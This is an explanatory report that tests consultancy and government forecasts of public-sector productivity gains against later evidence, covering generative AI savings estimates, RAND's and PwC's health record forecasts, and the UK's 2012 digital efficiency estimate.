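# How reliable are consultancy forecasts of AI productivity gains in the public sector?

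## What these forecasts claim and how a forecast can be checked

Governments have bought computers, websites and data systems for decades, often after a forecast that the purchase would save money or let the same staff do more. Consultancies, technology companies, think tanks and governments produce these forecasts, and many recent ones are about AI. A typical forecast gives one large sum, a country or region, and a year.

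Public First, a British policy consultancy, estimated that generative AI (software that writes text or code on request) could save the UK public sector up to £38 billion a year by 2030. Google Cloud commissioned the work, which Chatterjee described in *Generative AI could save UK's public sector up to £38 billion*. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast productivity gains of $1.75 trillion a year by 2033 for governments worldwide in *Unlocking GenAI Opportunities in the Government*. Implement Consulting Group estimated a €100 billion opportunity for public administrations in the European Union, according to *The AI Revolution in EU Digital Government* by McDonagh (2025), who runs Google Cloud's public sector business in the region.

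The British figure of £38 billion equals about 16% of the UK public sector's wage bill, which was £240 billion in 2022–23 according to the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce*.

### Productivity when nothing has a price

Productivity is output per unit of input. In public services, output is what a service delivers, adjusted for quality where possible, and input is the staff, money and equipment it uses.

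Productivity is fairly easy to measure for a private company. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) compares two umbrella makers that each sell £200 million of umbrellas. One spends £100 million and the other £50 million, so the second is more productive. Prices also roughly reflect quality, because customers pay more for a better umbrella. State schools don't charge pupils, so their teaching has no price. Statisticians could value it at what it cost to provide, but then output would always equal input and measured productivity could never change.

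The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, measures the output of most public services by counting activities and weighting each one by its cost. Suppose a hospital carries out 1,000 knee operations at £6,000 each and 10,000 outpatient appointments at £150 each, for a total of £7.5 million. Ten per cent more operations would raise its output by 8%, but ten per cent more appointments would raise it by only 2%. If the hospital uses 5% more staff, supplies and equipment to carry out the extra operations, its productivity rises by just under 3%. The ONS then adjusts output for quality, using measures such as survival after operations, waiting times and patient surveys in healthcare, and attainment in education.

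This works only where output can be counted. For defence, immigration and a range of other government services, which make up about a third of all public service output, the ONS assumes that output equals input. A defence ministry that used AI to do the same work with a tenth fewer staff would therefore show a fall in output and no change in productivity. In adult social care, the ONS measures only 37% of output directly. It scheduled its first separate productivity estimate for policing for March 2026. The annual figures also lag by about two years.

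National statistics can rarely confirm or refute a forecast about one technology, so the evidence has to come from audits, evaluations and trials. The ONS method is still useful for reading these because it counts bought-in goods, services and equipment as inputs alongside staff, so the licence fee for an AI tool is weighed against the hours the tool frees.

### Four gains that headlines merge

Time saved is the most common measure, but it is easy to misread because saving time doesn't always reduce spending. In *The Government Efficiency Framework*, HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, gives the example of a team of ten that answers 100 customer queries an hour, then 150 with a new IT system. The team has become more productive, but the department spends as much on it as before. The Treasury calls this a non-cash-releasing saving.

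A cashable saving is a gain that lets a budget be cut. The same team could go on answering 100 queries an hour with seven people, and the department would then spend less. According to the Treasury, which of the two outcomes occurs depends on whether someone decides to reduce the budget. It also lets a department report a saving only if the gain is net of the cost of achieving it, recurs in later years, is counted only once across government, and does not damage performance or push costs onto another body. Small amounts of time are especially hard to turn into cash. If 40 officials each save twelve minutes a day, the total on paper equals one eight-hour post, but none of their posts has become unnecessary.

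Quality can improve without either of these things happening. A project may aim only for better decisions or kinder care, but the UK government notes in *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025) that higher quality and avoided spending do not produce cashable savings. Saving time can also conflict with improving quality. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Parker works, that AI transcription could leave more time for the people in their care, while some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Hoskins (2025), in *An Old Challenge in the New Era*, imagines a police force that uses AI to write up witness statements. Officers finish sooner, but if the statements are less accurate, prosecutors must check them and courts must hear challenges, which may slow the justice system as a whole.

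Wider economic benefits fall outside the public budget. They include the hours citizens save on forms and the business that starts earlier because a permit came through faster. In its AI action plan, the British government expected AI to add £400 billion by 2030, a figure for the whole UK economy, according to a minister's written answer in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Treasury would gain only through tax receipts.

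ITPro's article *AI could help UK government stretch budgets, says Google Cloud* described Google Cloud's £38 billion estimate as "staff time and costs" and set it beside a Treasury target to cut budgets by £12 billion, as if freed hours could meet a spending target. The estimate also leaves out the cost of adopting AI, as TechRadar pointed out in *AI could save the public sector billions*.

### How forecasters arrive at a number

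A top-down estimate applies a percentage to a whole area of spending. BCG's *Benefits of AI in Government* estimates that governments can save up to 35% of budget costs over ten years in the areas AI affects, compared with 10–15% from conventional cost-cutting. For a department that spends £2 billion a year on processing cases, that would be up to £700 million. The result depends almost entirely on judgements about how much spending AI affects and whether an ordinary agency can match the agencies the percentage came from.

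A bottom-up estimate adds up gains for separate tasks, transactions or services. If a licensing office handles a million telephone applications a year at £8 each and could handle them online at £1, the forecast saving is £7 million. Anyone can check the volumes and unit costs afterwards. The usual mistake is to treat the whole £8 as avoidable. It is an average that includes managers, software and a building, and those costs stay when half the callers have gone online. Adding up many such items can also count the same saving twice. According to Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025), the British government's estimate of £45 billion a year from digital technology is a sum of this general kind, made up of gains from reducing fraud, transforming services and raising workforce productivity.

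Task exposure is the share of a job's tasks that forecasters judge a technology able to do or speed up. They list the tasks in each occupation, rate each one, convert the ratings into hours and value the hours at the going wage. On a wage bill of £240 billion, each percentage point of staff time saved in the forecast is worth £2.4 billion a year, so modest changes in the ratings change the headline estimate by billions. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, used such time savings to estimate cost savings. Public First likewise reported that AI could automate up to a third of daily public sector tasks (Horton, 2024, *Research pitches AI to relieve under-pressure public services*). Even an accurate rating of what the software can do doesn't show whether any office will reorganise its work around it.

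Forecasts that scale up a pilot sound the most solid because they start from observed results. The economist Diane Coyle cites a council that claims AI cut administrative time in adult social care by 44%, and she says extending such results across the public sector is a significant challenge. If paperwork takes half of a social worker's week, cutting it by 44% frees 22% of the week, so a forecaster who applies 44% to the whole pay bill overstates the gain by a factor of two. Pilot teams are also often volunteers with more support than later users will get. Parker warns that staff in some studies have to guess how much time they saved and cannot answer that a task took longer.

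### Potential estimates and likely-effect forecasts

Any of these methods can produce either a potential estimate or a likely-effect forecast. A potential estimate is what a government could gain if it fully adopted a technology and used it well, usually with no date and no allowance for obstacles. A likely-effect forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen by a given date, after allowing for partial adoption, costs and obstacles.

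A hypothetical benefits agency trials a tool for summarising case files. The trial suggests that using the tool in every office on every suitable case would free staff time worth £100 million a year, which is the potential estimate. By year five, half the offices will have the tool, which reduces the gain to £50 million. Staff in those offices will skip it for some cases and spend time checking its summaries in others, so they will get about 60% of the benefit seen in the trial, or £30 million. Licences, training and support will cost £15 million a year, leaving a likely-effect forecast of £15 million for year five.

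Suppose an evaluator finds a net gain of £12 million in year five. The realisation rate, which is the measured gain divided by the forecast gain, is 80% against the likely-effect forecast and 12% against the potential estimate. A critic could call the tool a failure and its supplier could call it a near-success, both based on correct calculations.

Headlines seldom make clear whether a figure is a forecast or an estimate of potential. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a British minister, made the distinction in May 2026, when she told Parliament that official analysis of what AI could take off government spending was "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). BCG's wording is less clear. One of its articles says the gains "will be valued" at $1.75 trillion a year by 2033, while its *What Will AI Do for Government?* (2026)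 uses the same sum to illustrate AI's "potential value". A date does not make a figure a forecast, because a forecaster can also attach a date such as 2030 to an estimate that assumes everything goes well. It is safer to check whether the calculation deducts anything for slow adoption, running costs and failure.

### Five questions for any forecast

To compare a forecast with what happened, a reader needs the answers to five questions:

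1. Who made the forecast, and who paid for it?
2. What did it predict, and by when? This includes which of the four gains it counted, whether it was a potential estimate or a likely-effect forecast, and whether it was net of costs.
3. Against which counterfactual did it measure the gain?
4. What did anyone measure afterwards, and who did the measuring?
5. What is the realisation rate, if the figures allow one?

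A company that sells AI benefits when forecasts of productivity gains are high, which gives readers reason to look harder at the assumptions in any forecast it produces or funds. Such a forecast is not necessarily wrong, and one from an author with no financial stake can be just as inaccurate.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the technology or policy, which often differs from the position at the start. Suppose an office with 100 staff introduces an AI tool and has 90 staff two years later. If it would have shrunk to 94 anyway because applications were falling, the tool accounts for four of the ten lost posts. Officials do not always make this comparison. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's guide to evaluation, distinguishes benefits management, which tracks whether an expected change arrives, from evaluation, which measures how much of the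 change the policy caused. A department that only tracks benefits can report that a project delivered everything it promised when much of the gain would have come without it. The tool's effect is difficult to measure later, because once every office has the tool there are no offices without it for comparison. This is a good reason to plan the evaluation as early as possible, as the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises.

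Who measured a saving matters about as much as who forecast it. An audit office or independent evaluator has less at stake in the result than the department that bought the system, and the supplier has the most. It also matters whether the reported saving has happened yet. The Treasury's framework grades each cash-releasing saving from 0, a basic idea with a savings profile, to 5, where actual spending reflects the saving. Grades 0 to 3 are forecasts, even when they appear in a table of savings. From 2026–27 British departments must report efficiency savings in their annual reports, which should make this kind of checking easier.

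A realisation rate is meaningful only when the outcome and the forecast measure the same thing. Dividing cash that left a budget by a forecast of staff time, or a net result by a gross prediction, gives a percentage that is hard to interpret. Where the two differ, the honest course is to convert one to match the other if the data permit, give a range if they allow only a partial conversion, and otherwise give no rate. The rate can be negative if a system costs more than it saves.

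### When a forecast cannot be scored

Nobody can yet compare the sums forecast for 2030 and 2033 with what governments actually spent, saved or delivered. Other forecasts give no date, so there is no set time to check them. An estimate of potential gains that assumes full adoption is also hard to disprove, because its author can always blame a shortfall on incomplete adoption. The gap between the estimate and the result is still worth recording, because it shows how much a budget-holder would have overcounted by taking the estimate at face value.

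More often, information is missing. The forecaster may never have published the calculation, so nobody can tell whether the forecast gain was time or cash. Governments can be as opaque about results. In *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*, the Institute for Government, a London think tank, asked the chancellor to publish as much detail on savings as the previous government had. In many cases nobody measured the outcome, which reflects on how the project was run but is not evidence that the gain was zero.

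If a government abandons a system before it works, a forecast of the system's likely effect still counts as a miss, because the forecaster should have allowed for the risk of cancellation. An estimate of the system's potential is not scored.

Surveys and trials can test some of a forecast's assumptions years before its target date. For example, a forecast of gains in 2030 may assume that half of all offices will use a tool by 2027, or that each user will save an hour a day.

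## Electronic health records: the RAND forecast of 2005 and the PwC forecast of 2013

An electronic health record replaces a patient's paper file with a computer record that doctors, nurses and pharmacists can read and update. Most systems also let doctors order tests and medicines on screen and warn them about harmful combinations. In 2005, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research organisation, estimated that such systems could save the United States more than $81 billion a year. In 2013, the consultancy PwC estimated that better use of information and technology could save health and social care in England about £4.4 billion a year. Both estimates helped win political support for digital records, and both are old enough to compare with later evidence.

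### How RAND reached $81 billion

When RAND did its study, only 20–25% of American hospitals and 15–20% of doctors' offices had adopted electronic medical records. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005) estimated what would happen if 90% did. The study's sponsors were General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson, Xerox and Cerner, which sold hospital record systems.

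The researchers started from published studies, most of them peer-reviewed, of what electronic systems had saved hospitals or clinics, for example by reducing repeated laboratory tests or spending on typing up dictated notes. They scaled each effect up to the whole country, allowing for the kind of provider that had reported it. They then simulated the spread of the systems over 10 and 15 years, along a curve typical of complex information technology in other industries, and credited each new adopter with at least part of the reported saving. Because the studies reported savings of different sizes, the researchers ran the simulation with many values drawn from the reported ranges and generally published the average.

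In the model, efficiency savings reached $77.4 billion a year by the fifteenth year. Shorter hospital stays accounted for $34.7 billion, less time spent by nurses on administration for $13.7 billion, and cheaper or fewer outpatient drugs for $11 billion. Preventing harmful drug reactions added about $1 billion in hospitals and $3.5 billion elsewhere, for a total of just under $82 billion.

The headline figure of $81 billion is the yearly saving at the end of the 15-year period, before subtracting the cost of the systems. Hospitals and doctors would have to spend about $115 billion on them over that period, and savings would be small in the early years. Hillestad (2008), in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, told a Senate committee that the net saving would average about $34 billion a year. Even if every assumption had been right, budgeting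 for $81 billion a year from the start would have overstated the average net saving by a factor of more than two.

Hillestad and colleagues described their figures as "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen" if providers widely adopted connected systems, used them effectively and changed how they delivered care. They also warned that hospitals might use the freed capacity to improve care instead of cutting spending. In this report's terms, the $81 billion was an estimate of potential, although it came with a 15-year timetable. It looked modest next to other figures of the time. Hillestad and colleagues calculated that health care spending would be $346 billion a year lower on average if information technology raised productivity in health care as fast as it had in retail, and McKinsey later put the value of data analytics to US health care at $300 billion a year.

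Two Harvard doctors, David Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler, objected in the same issue of *Health Affairs*. They argued that computer vendors had promised such savings for 30 years, and that RAND was assuming the whole country could connect its systems, which nobody had yet done. They also pointed out who had paid for the research, according to *Projected Savings from Electronic Medical Records Called Illusory* (2005), published by Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP). PNHP campaigns for national health insurance, so the critics had an interest of their own.

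### The Congressional Budget Office's critique

The Congressional Budget Office estimates what proposed laws would cost or save. By 2008 Congress was considering several proposals to promote electronic records, and the office had to decide whether it could use RAND's figure to estimate their effects. Its *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008) concluded that it could not, for three main reasons.

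RAND had estimated the potential effect, whereas the budget office needed the likely one. The two differed largely because most American insurers paid doctors a separate fee for each visit, test or procedure. If an electronic record shows a doctor that a patient had a blood test last week, the doctor may not order another. The insurer saves money, but a clinic that does its own testing loses a fee. RAND's assumption of "appropriate changes in health care" amounted to assuming that somebody would fix this problem. Hillestad and colleagues listed it among the barriers to adoption, but their $81 billion estimate did not allow for it.

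RAND also based its estimate only on studies that found savings. Its researchers attributed reports of no effect or a negative effect to poor or unfinished implementation and excluded them. Suppose ten hospitals install a system, five cut their costs by 10% and five save nothing. The average saving is 5%, but an analyst who leaves out the failures will forecast 10% for the country. Some of the failures might well have succeeded with time, but a national programme will include hospitals that install systems badly, so a forecast of its results has to include them too.

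RAND also measured savings against the level of adoption in 2004, which assumes that no more hospitals or doctors would have bought systems without new policy, though many would have. If adoption would have reached 65% anyway and a law raises it to 90%, only the last 25 percentage points are due to the law.

The Congressional Budget Office also examined individual items in RAND's estimate, and its most damaging criticism was of the largest, the savings from shorter hospital stays. RAND assumed that if patients spent 10% less time in hospital, the cost of their stays would fall by 10%. But electronic records mostly shorten a stay by getting tests and procedures done sooner, which moves some of the cost to earlier days without removing it. Hospitals also shorten stays by discharging patients to nursing facilities, which then bear part of the cost. The evidence on length of stay came from three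 studies, two of which each covered a single hospital and found reductions of 5% and 30%. The third used data from 1996, when hospitals were already cutting costs under pressure from insurers.

RAND's estimate of savings on paper files had a similar weakness. It applied the experience of recent adopters to every doctor's office, but about half of American doctors worked in practices with fewer than four practitioners. In a small practice, the person who fetches the files also answers the phone and sends the bills, so the practice can't cut the job when it stops using paper files.

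### RAND's reply and the budget office's answer

RAND sent the budget office a letter signed by Hillestad and Robert Brook, who ran RAND's health research, according to Nextgov's *Feud erupts over forecasts of health IT's long-term costs*. In an accompanying paper, *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs and Benefits*, the researchers called their estimate conservative. They had left out possible savings from simpler billing, research using large databases of records, and better care for chronic illness. They had also required more than one source of evidence for every benefit they counted and published their models so that anyone could change the assumptions.

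RAND replied to criticism about the missing negative studies that it had excluded only a few cases, mainly of errors, and had assumed that systems which caused errors would not spread. According to the 2005 paper, however, RAND also set aside findings of no effect.

Peter Orszag, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, replied in the office's *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that the additional benefits were possible but needed much more than computers. To learn from millions of records, somebody would have to build the databases, pay for the studies and then persuade doctors to change their practice. I think the more basic problem with the word "conservative" is that leaving out some benefits does not correct an overestimate of the rest.

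The two sides also disagreed about the baseline. RAND said that its model did not freeze adoption at the 2004 level, because adoption rose along the 15-year curve. Orszag replied that RAND credited the whole rise with savings, although much of it would happen under existing law. In his own testimony, Hillestad estimated that a three-year subsidy to doctors would bring about $16 billion in extra savings over 15 years. The savings due to the policy were therefore about a tenth of the $159 billion in total 15-year savings that the 2005 model projected for doctors' offices.

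Orszag added that the office had criticised the analysis and how people had used it in the policy debate, not RAND's decision to take money from health technology companies. RAND had published its assumptions, so readers could check them, and the faults would have been the same whoever had funded the study.

In 2009 Congress was considering the HITECH Act, which would pay hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records and later penalise those that did not. The Congressional Budget Office (2009) expected 45% of hospitals and 65% of doctors to have suitable systems by 2019 without the law, and 70% and 90% with it. It estimated that this extra adoption would cut health care costs by about 0.3% between 2011 and 2019. If savings rose in proportion to adoption, the 70-point rise that RAND modelled would cut spending by roughly 1%, compared with RAND's forecast of 4%. The office also expected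 the law to cost the federal government more than it saved. For the version that Congress passed, it forecast $32.7 billion in Medicare and Medicaid payments and $12.5 billion in savings to the two programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*.

### RAND's reassessment in 2013

Two other RAND researchers, Art Kellermann and Spencer Jones, revisited the forecast in 2013. RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information Technology* (2013) reported that the technology had not delivered the promised savings and that evidence on its safety and efficiency was mixed.

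Kellermann and Jones (2013), in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises*, went through the conditions that the 2005 paper had attached to its estimate and found that American health care had met none of them:

- **Wide adoption.** About 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals used even a basic electronic record. The 2005 model had savings of $59 billion a year by this point, its tenth year.
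- **Connected systems.** Vendors had not designed their products to exchange records with those of competitors.
- **Effective use.** Many doctors found the systems slow and awkward, and few vendors made products that were easy for clinicians to use.
- **Changes in health care.** Insurers still mostly paid a fee for each service, and many vendors designed their software mainly to support documentation and billing.

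Better billing software could even raise costs for whoever paid the bills. The Conversable Economist's *Why Has Health Information Technology Been Ineffective?* (2013) quotes a *New York Times* analysis that Kellermann and Jones cited. The analysis found that hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, in 2010 than five years earlier, at least partly because they had changed the billing codes they assigned to emergency patients. Billing more fully for the same treatment does not make a hospital less productive, but it costs Medicare more.

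Kellermann and Jones blamed the design and use of the technology, not the 2005 analysis, and expected the savings to arrive once the conditions for them were met. This is a fair defence of an estimate of potential savings, but it doesn't help a finance ministry decide how much to cut from next year's budget.

RAND also noted in its announcement that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion since 2005. This growth does not refute the forecast, because spending rises with prices, an ageing population and new treatments, and might have risen by $880 billion without electronic records. RAND had not promised the full saving by 2013 either. To find an effect worth 4% of spending, researchers have to compare similar providers with and without electronic records.

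### Costs after electronic records spread

Adoption sped up once the HITECH payments began. Federal surveys found that by 2017 about 96% of general hospitals and 80% of office-based doctors had a government-certified record system. The budget office's forecast had been too low for hospitals and somewhat too high for doctors, but by then the country had largely met RAND's condition of wide adoption.

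The studies that compare providers do not show savings on the scale RAND forecast. *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (Agha, 2014) followed 2.5 million Medicare admissions to about 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005. Hospitals that adopted the technology billed about 1.3% more and showed no sign of savings even five years later. *Effect of Electronic Health Records on Health Care Costs* (Adler-Milstein, Salzberg and colleagues, 2013) compared Massachusetts communities whose doctors received electronic records with communities whose doctors did not. Outpatient spending grew more slowly in the communities with electronic records, but the effect on total spending was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

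Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2014), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, offer the best support for Kellermann and Jones. They studied hospitals' operating costs between 1996 and 2009 and found that costs rose at first after hospitals adopted electronic records. Costs fell after about three years in places with strong local IT skills, but elsewhere they were still higher after six years. Savings therefore depended on conditions that many hospitals did not have.

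All three studies cover providers that adopted electronic records before the HITECH payments had much effect. Later systems may work better, but almost no hospitals remain without electronic records for comparison. On the available evidence, RAND's $81 billion was far too high as a guide to what adoption alone would save. It is still unknown whether the figure was right for a reformed health system.

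### PwC's £4.4 billion for England

England's National Health Service (NHS) launched its National Programme for IT in 2002 to make each patient's electronic record available wherever they were treated. In 2011 the government decided to dismantle the programme, after spending that auditors estimated at £9.8 billion.

In December 2012 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, commissioned PwC to look for further benefits from information and technology, and the consultants had four weeks, over Christmas, to do it. PwC's *A review of the potential benefits from the better use of information* (2013) estimated these benefits at about £4.4 billion a year, on top of what the government expected from its existing strategy. The government's estimate had been £5.1 billion over ten years, after costs and discounting, or about £0.5 billion a year.

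Only £1.7 billion of the £4.4 billion came from PwC's own list of actions. The other £2.7 billion came from an earlier government project called Digital First, and PwC noted that a later review had stressed how difficult those benefits would be to achieve. PwC also warned that it had relied on secondary information and had not tested its proposals with NHS bodies, and that the figures needed significant further work.

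PwC's estimate for electronic prescribing in hospitals shows how the method worked:

1. Harmful reactions to medicines cost the NHS about £1.9 billion a year in hospital admissions.
2. Half of these reactions are preventable, which leaves £950 million.
3. Electronic prescribing could prevent 60% of those, worth £570 million. The 60% came from one hospital in Doncaster, where a study had found the potential for such a reduction.
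4. About half of hospitals already had a system or soon would, which leaves £285 million.
5. Running costs of £15 million a year bring the net saving to £270 million.

The estimate has several weaknesses, although each step looks reasonable and PwC, like RAND, called its approach conservative. The £1.9 billion is the cost of patients admitted because of a reaction to medicines, and many of them would have been taking medicines prescribed by their GP, which a hospital system would not have checked. PwC treated one hospital's potential as the expected result for all hospitals. Its costs left out project management, staff time for changing working practices and ward computers. An avoided admission also frees a bed, which the NHS usually fills with another patient, so little of the saving would be cash.

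Two days after the date on PwC's report, Hunt called on the NHS to go paperless by 2018. In *From notepad to iPad*, Hunt (2013) said that hospitals had a major incentive to invest "because the savings are so enormous", and gave the figure of £4.4 billion a year without the "could" in PwC's report. The report did not mention the National Programme for IT, as Digital Health's *PwC finds 'even more' IT savings* (2013) pointed out, although the programme was the most obvious guide to what might go wrong.

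### What happened to the paperless NHS

The NHS missed the 2018 target. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in the NHS* (2020) reported that health leaders had replaced it with a target for hospitals to reach a "core level of digitisation" by 2024. In 2017 only 54% of NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, said their staff could rely on digital records for the information they needed when they needed it. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee called the new target "watered down", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs unconvinced NHS has learned lessons from failed IT programmes*.

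The cost was also uncertain. PwC judged that most of its priority actions would cost less than £150 million each to introduce. By 2020 NHS leaders expected to need about £8.1 billion for their wider digital plans, and the National Audit Office considered that estimate to be based on very limited data. The NHS also had no comparable information on the lifetime costs of different kinds of record system.

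We can't calculate how much of the £4.4 billion was realised, because nobody tracked the savings that PwC had listed. The closest available figure is for the service that sends GPs' prescriptions to pharmacies electronically. The NHS Long Term Plan's *Digitally-enabled care will go mainstream across the NHS* credits it with saving £136 million between 2013 and 2016, or about £45 million a year. But PwC had not estimated savings for that service, so this figure can't be compared with a forecast.

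Electronic records did eventually spread. In a written answer titled *Medical Records*, health minister Ahmed (2026) put government investment at £1.9 billion and expected 95% of trusts to have a new or upgraded system by March 2026. But the NHS still uses paper records. It spent almost £240 million storing patient records in 2024–25, and more than 200 sites still used only paper, according to a King's Fund analysis reported in Pharmafile's *NHS spends £240m storing patient records as digital reforms gather pace* (2026). Training has also lagged. Fewer than half of NHS staff in a Health Foundation survey said they had been taught to use their record system for their own role, according to a question answered by Merron (2026) in *Medical Records*.

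Baroness Merron, also a health minister, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that digitally mature trusts had a 13% lower cost per admission (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). This is the most encouraging figure for England, but it compares different trusts, not the same trusts before and after they digitised. The National Audit Office had found that trusts with a single organisation-wide system tended to be the most digitally mature, and that not every trust could afford one. Digitally mature trusts may have lower costs for other reasons, such as better funding or management.

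The latest official forecast is more careful than PwC's. *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS's technology* (2026) puts the benefits of the current programme at £43 billion by March 2036. Officials reduced each benefit according to their confidence in it, so a saving of £100 million with 30% confidence counts as £30 million. The part of the programme that follows on from electronic records is worth £15.3 billion, and its confidence levels range from 2% to 30%. Most of that sum is staff time, and officials treat all of it as non-cash-releasing.

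## Moving government services online: forecasts from 2000 to 2012 and GOV.UK Verify

A hospital has to reorganise its wards to gain much from electronic records. Moving a government form online looks simpler because citizens type in their own details and the government no longer pays a clerk to do it. Forecasters tried to predict how many people would switch and how much governments would save as a result.

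### Forecasts from the first years of e-government

The market research firm Forrester (2000) forecast in *By 2006, US Government Will Collect $602 Billion Over The Net* that US federal, state and local governments would collect 15% of fees and taxes online by 2006 and receive 333 million online applications and reports that year. It had interviewed officials who were already running e-government projects, and they were likely to be more optimistic than officials in the average city hall. Within a year, Wright (2001) repeated the $602 billion figure in testimony to the US Senate.

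The money forecast is hard to check. The federal government's electronic tax payment system took in $1.8 trillion in the 2005 fiscal year, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2006). That is three times what Forrester expected from all levels of government a year later. But the $1.8 trillion includes payments businesses made by telephone as well as over the internet. Forrester's forecast was far too low if it meant any electronic payment, but if it meant only payments through a website, this figure doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

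In 1998 Congress set a goal that taxpayers should file 80% of tax returns electronically by 2007. The share of individual returns filed this way rose from about 20% in 1998 to about 54% in 2006, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Oversight Board's *2006 e-Filing report* concluded that the IRS would miss the goal. The 80% was a target rather than a forecast, but use still lagged behind what politicians had thought reasonable. The IRS (2007) counted more than 80 million electronic returns of all types in the 2006 fiscal year, about a quarter of the submissions Forrester had forecast for all governments in the country combined.

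Electronic filing saved the IRS a small share of its costs. It spared staff from opening paper returns, typing them in and storing them. *E-filing trails 80 percent goal* (Mosquera, 2007) reported that IRS staff spent 36% less time processing returns in 2006 than in 1999, about what one would expect when the share of individual returns on paper had fallen by roughly two-fifths. The agency estimated that this saved $78 million in pay, benefits and overtime in 2006. Its total costs were about $9 billion, based on 42 cents for each $100 of tax collected and revenue of $2.2 trillion. Moving more than half of individual returns off paper had saved less than 1% of that, because processing returns is only a small part of what a tax agency does.

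Forrester was more cautious about savings than about use. Its report on company taxes in Europe argued that electronic filing could save governments 70% of filing costs, but that political constraints and indifferent businesses would stop them from doing so. Many later forecasters did not separate potential from likely effects in this way. Forrester later found that few Americans had taken to online government, because many still preferred to phone or visit when they had a personal question.

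On this evidence, forecasts of use were easier to check than forecasts of savings, because tax agencies count returns every year. It is less clear that forecasts of use were more accurate.

### How the British government reached £1.7 billion

In November 2012 the Cabinet Office's *Digital Efficiency Report* estimated that the British government could save £1.7–1.8 billion a year by moving its services online. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, had set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) a year earlier to lead the work.

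The estimate rests on the difference in cost between one channel and another. In 2011–12 each booking for a practical driving test cost £6.62 by post, £4.11 by phone and £0.22 online. The agency in charge handled about 1.94 million bookings a year, 77% of them online and the rest by phone. If the online share rose to 82%, the calculation would run as follows:

1. Five per cent of 1.94 million bookings is about 97,000 bookings that move from phone to web.
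2. Each one saves £4.11 minus £0.22, or £3.89.
3. The forecast saving is about £378,000 a year.

Officials did this on a larger scale in two ways. In the top-down version, they estimated from departmental accounts that government spent £6–9 billion a year on transactions such as applications, bookings and payments. Using the relative cost of each channel, they calculated that this would fall by £1.7 billion if 82% of transactions were online. In the bottom-up version, they measured how much 17 services with an existing online channel had saved for every percentage point of use that moved online. They then applied these rates to more than 650 services and estimated savings of £1.8 billion.

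The two results don't independently confirm each other, because the top-down version took many of its cost ratios from the same 17 services and both used the same assumption of 82% online use. Officials chose 82% because their research had found that this share of British adults was online and could use a simple digital service. In effect, they assumed that everyone who could use an online service would do so.

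The choice of cost ratios affected the estimate even more. Officials estimated a saving of £3.7 billion when they used figures from local councils, where a face-to-face transaction cost £8.62 and an online one cost pennies. The estimate fell to £1.4 billion when they used the average savings in the 17 case studies. The Cabinet Office published both results and most of its other assumptions, so readers could see how much the total depended on this choice.

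About a third of the total, some £0.6 billion, would go to people who pay fees for services, through lower prices, rather than to the Treasury. The total included savings that departments had already written into their plans, so adding it to those plans would count some money twice. It also left out the cost of building the online services, as the National Audit Office pointed out in *Digital Britain 2* (2013).

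Officials expected use to rise along the curve that the 17 services had followed, with savings of £0.6 billion in 2014–15 and £1.0 billion in 2016–17. The Cabinet Office (2012) press notice gave a figure of £1.7 billion a year "beyond 2015", which is faster than the curve. Government Digital Service's blog post *The Digital Efficiency report* (2012) said that officials expected to revise the estimate upwards as evidence came in.

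### The savings depended on closing offices and cutting jobs

Staff costs made up 78% of the forecast saving and buildings 12%. The Cabinet Office calculated that government would need at least 40,000 fewer full-time posts. It acknowledged that departments often struggle to cut staff costs, and that an office network may cost the same to run even after many customers move online.

In the driving test example, the £4.11 cost of a phone booking is an average that includes fixed costs. If 97,000 callers move online but the agency keeps the same staff and lease, the phone service still costs about £1.8 million a year. That cost is spread over fewer calls, so the cost per call rises from £4.11 to about £5.25. The agency also pays 22p for each new online booking, so it spends about £21,000 more in total, although the cost-per-transaction method shows a saving of £378,000.

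The driving agency did cut its costs. Its bookings staff fell from 400 in 2003 to 75 in 2012, and it closed one of its two contact centres in 2008. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, cut more than 2,700 posts over five years as businesses and individuals filed online. Real cases therefore supported the forecast, but its assumption that hundreds of other services would make similar savings was weak.

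### What auditors could confirm

In 2015 GDS announced that digital and technology work had saved £1.7 billion in 2014–15. This looks as if the forecast had come true early, but the number measures something else. The breakdown in Government Digital Service's *How digital and technology transformation saved £1.7bn last year* (2015) covers the £600 million that came from GDS's own work:

- **Spending controls:** £391 million
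- **A shared government network:** £103.8 million
- **Replacing departmental websites with GOV.UK:** £61.5 million
- **GOV.UK Verify:** £36.5 million
- **Redesigned services not counted elsewhere, such as prison visit bookings:** £7.3 million

Under spending controls, GDS checks departments' spending plans. If a department asks for £10 million for a computer system and GDS approves £7 million, GDS counts a saving of £3 million, even if the department spent nothing on such systems the year before. Such a saving can be legitimate, but it has little to do with citizens filling in forms online.

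The redesigned services are the item closest to the 2012 forecast, but a realisation rate cannot be calculated from their £7.3 million. That figure covers one programme, while the £600 million that officials had expected for 2014–15 covered every department's services.

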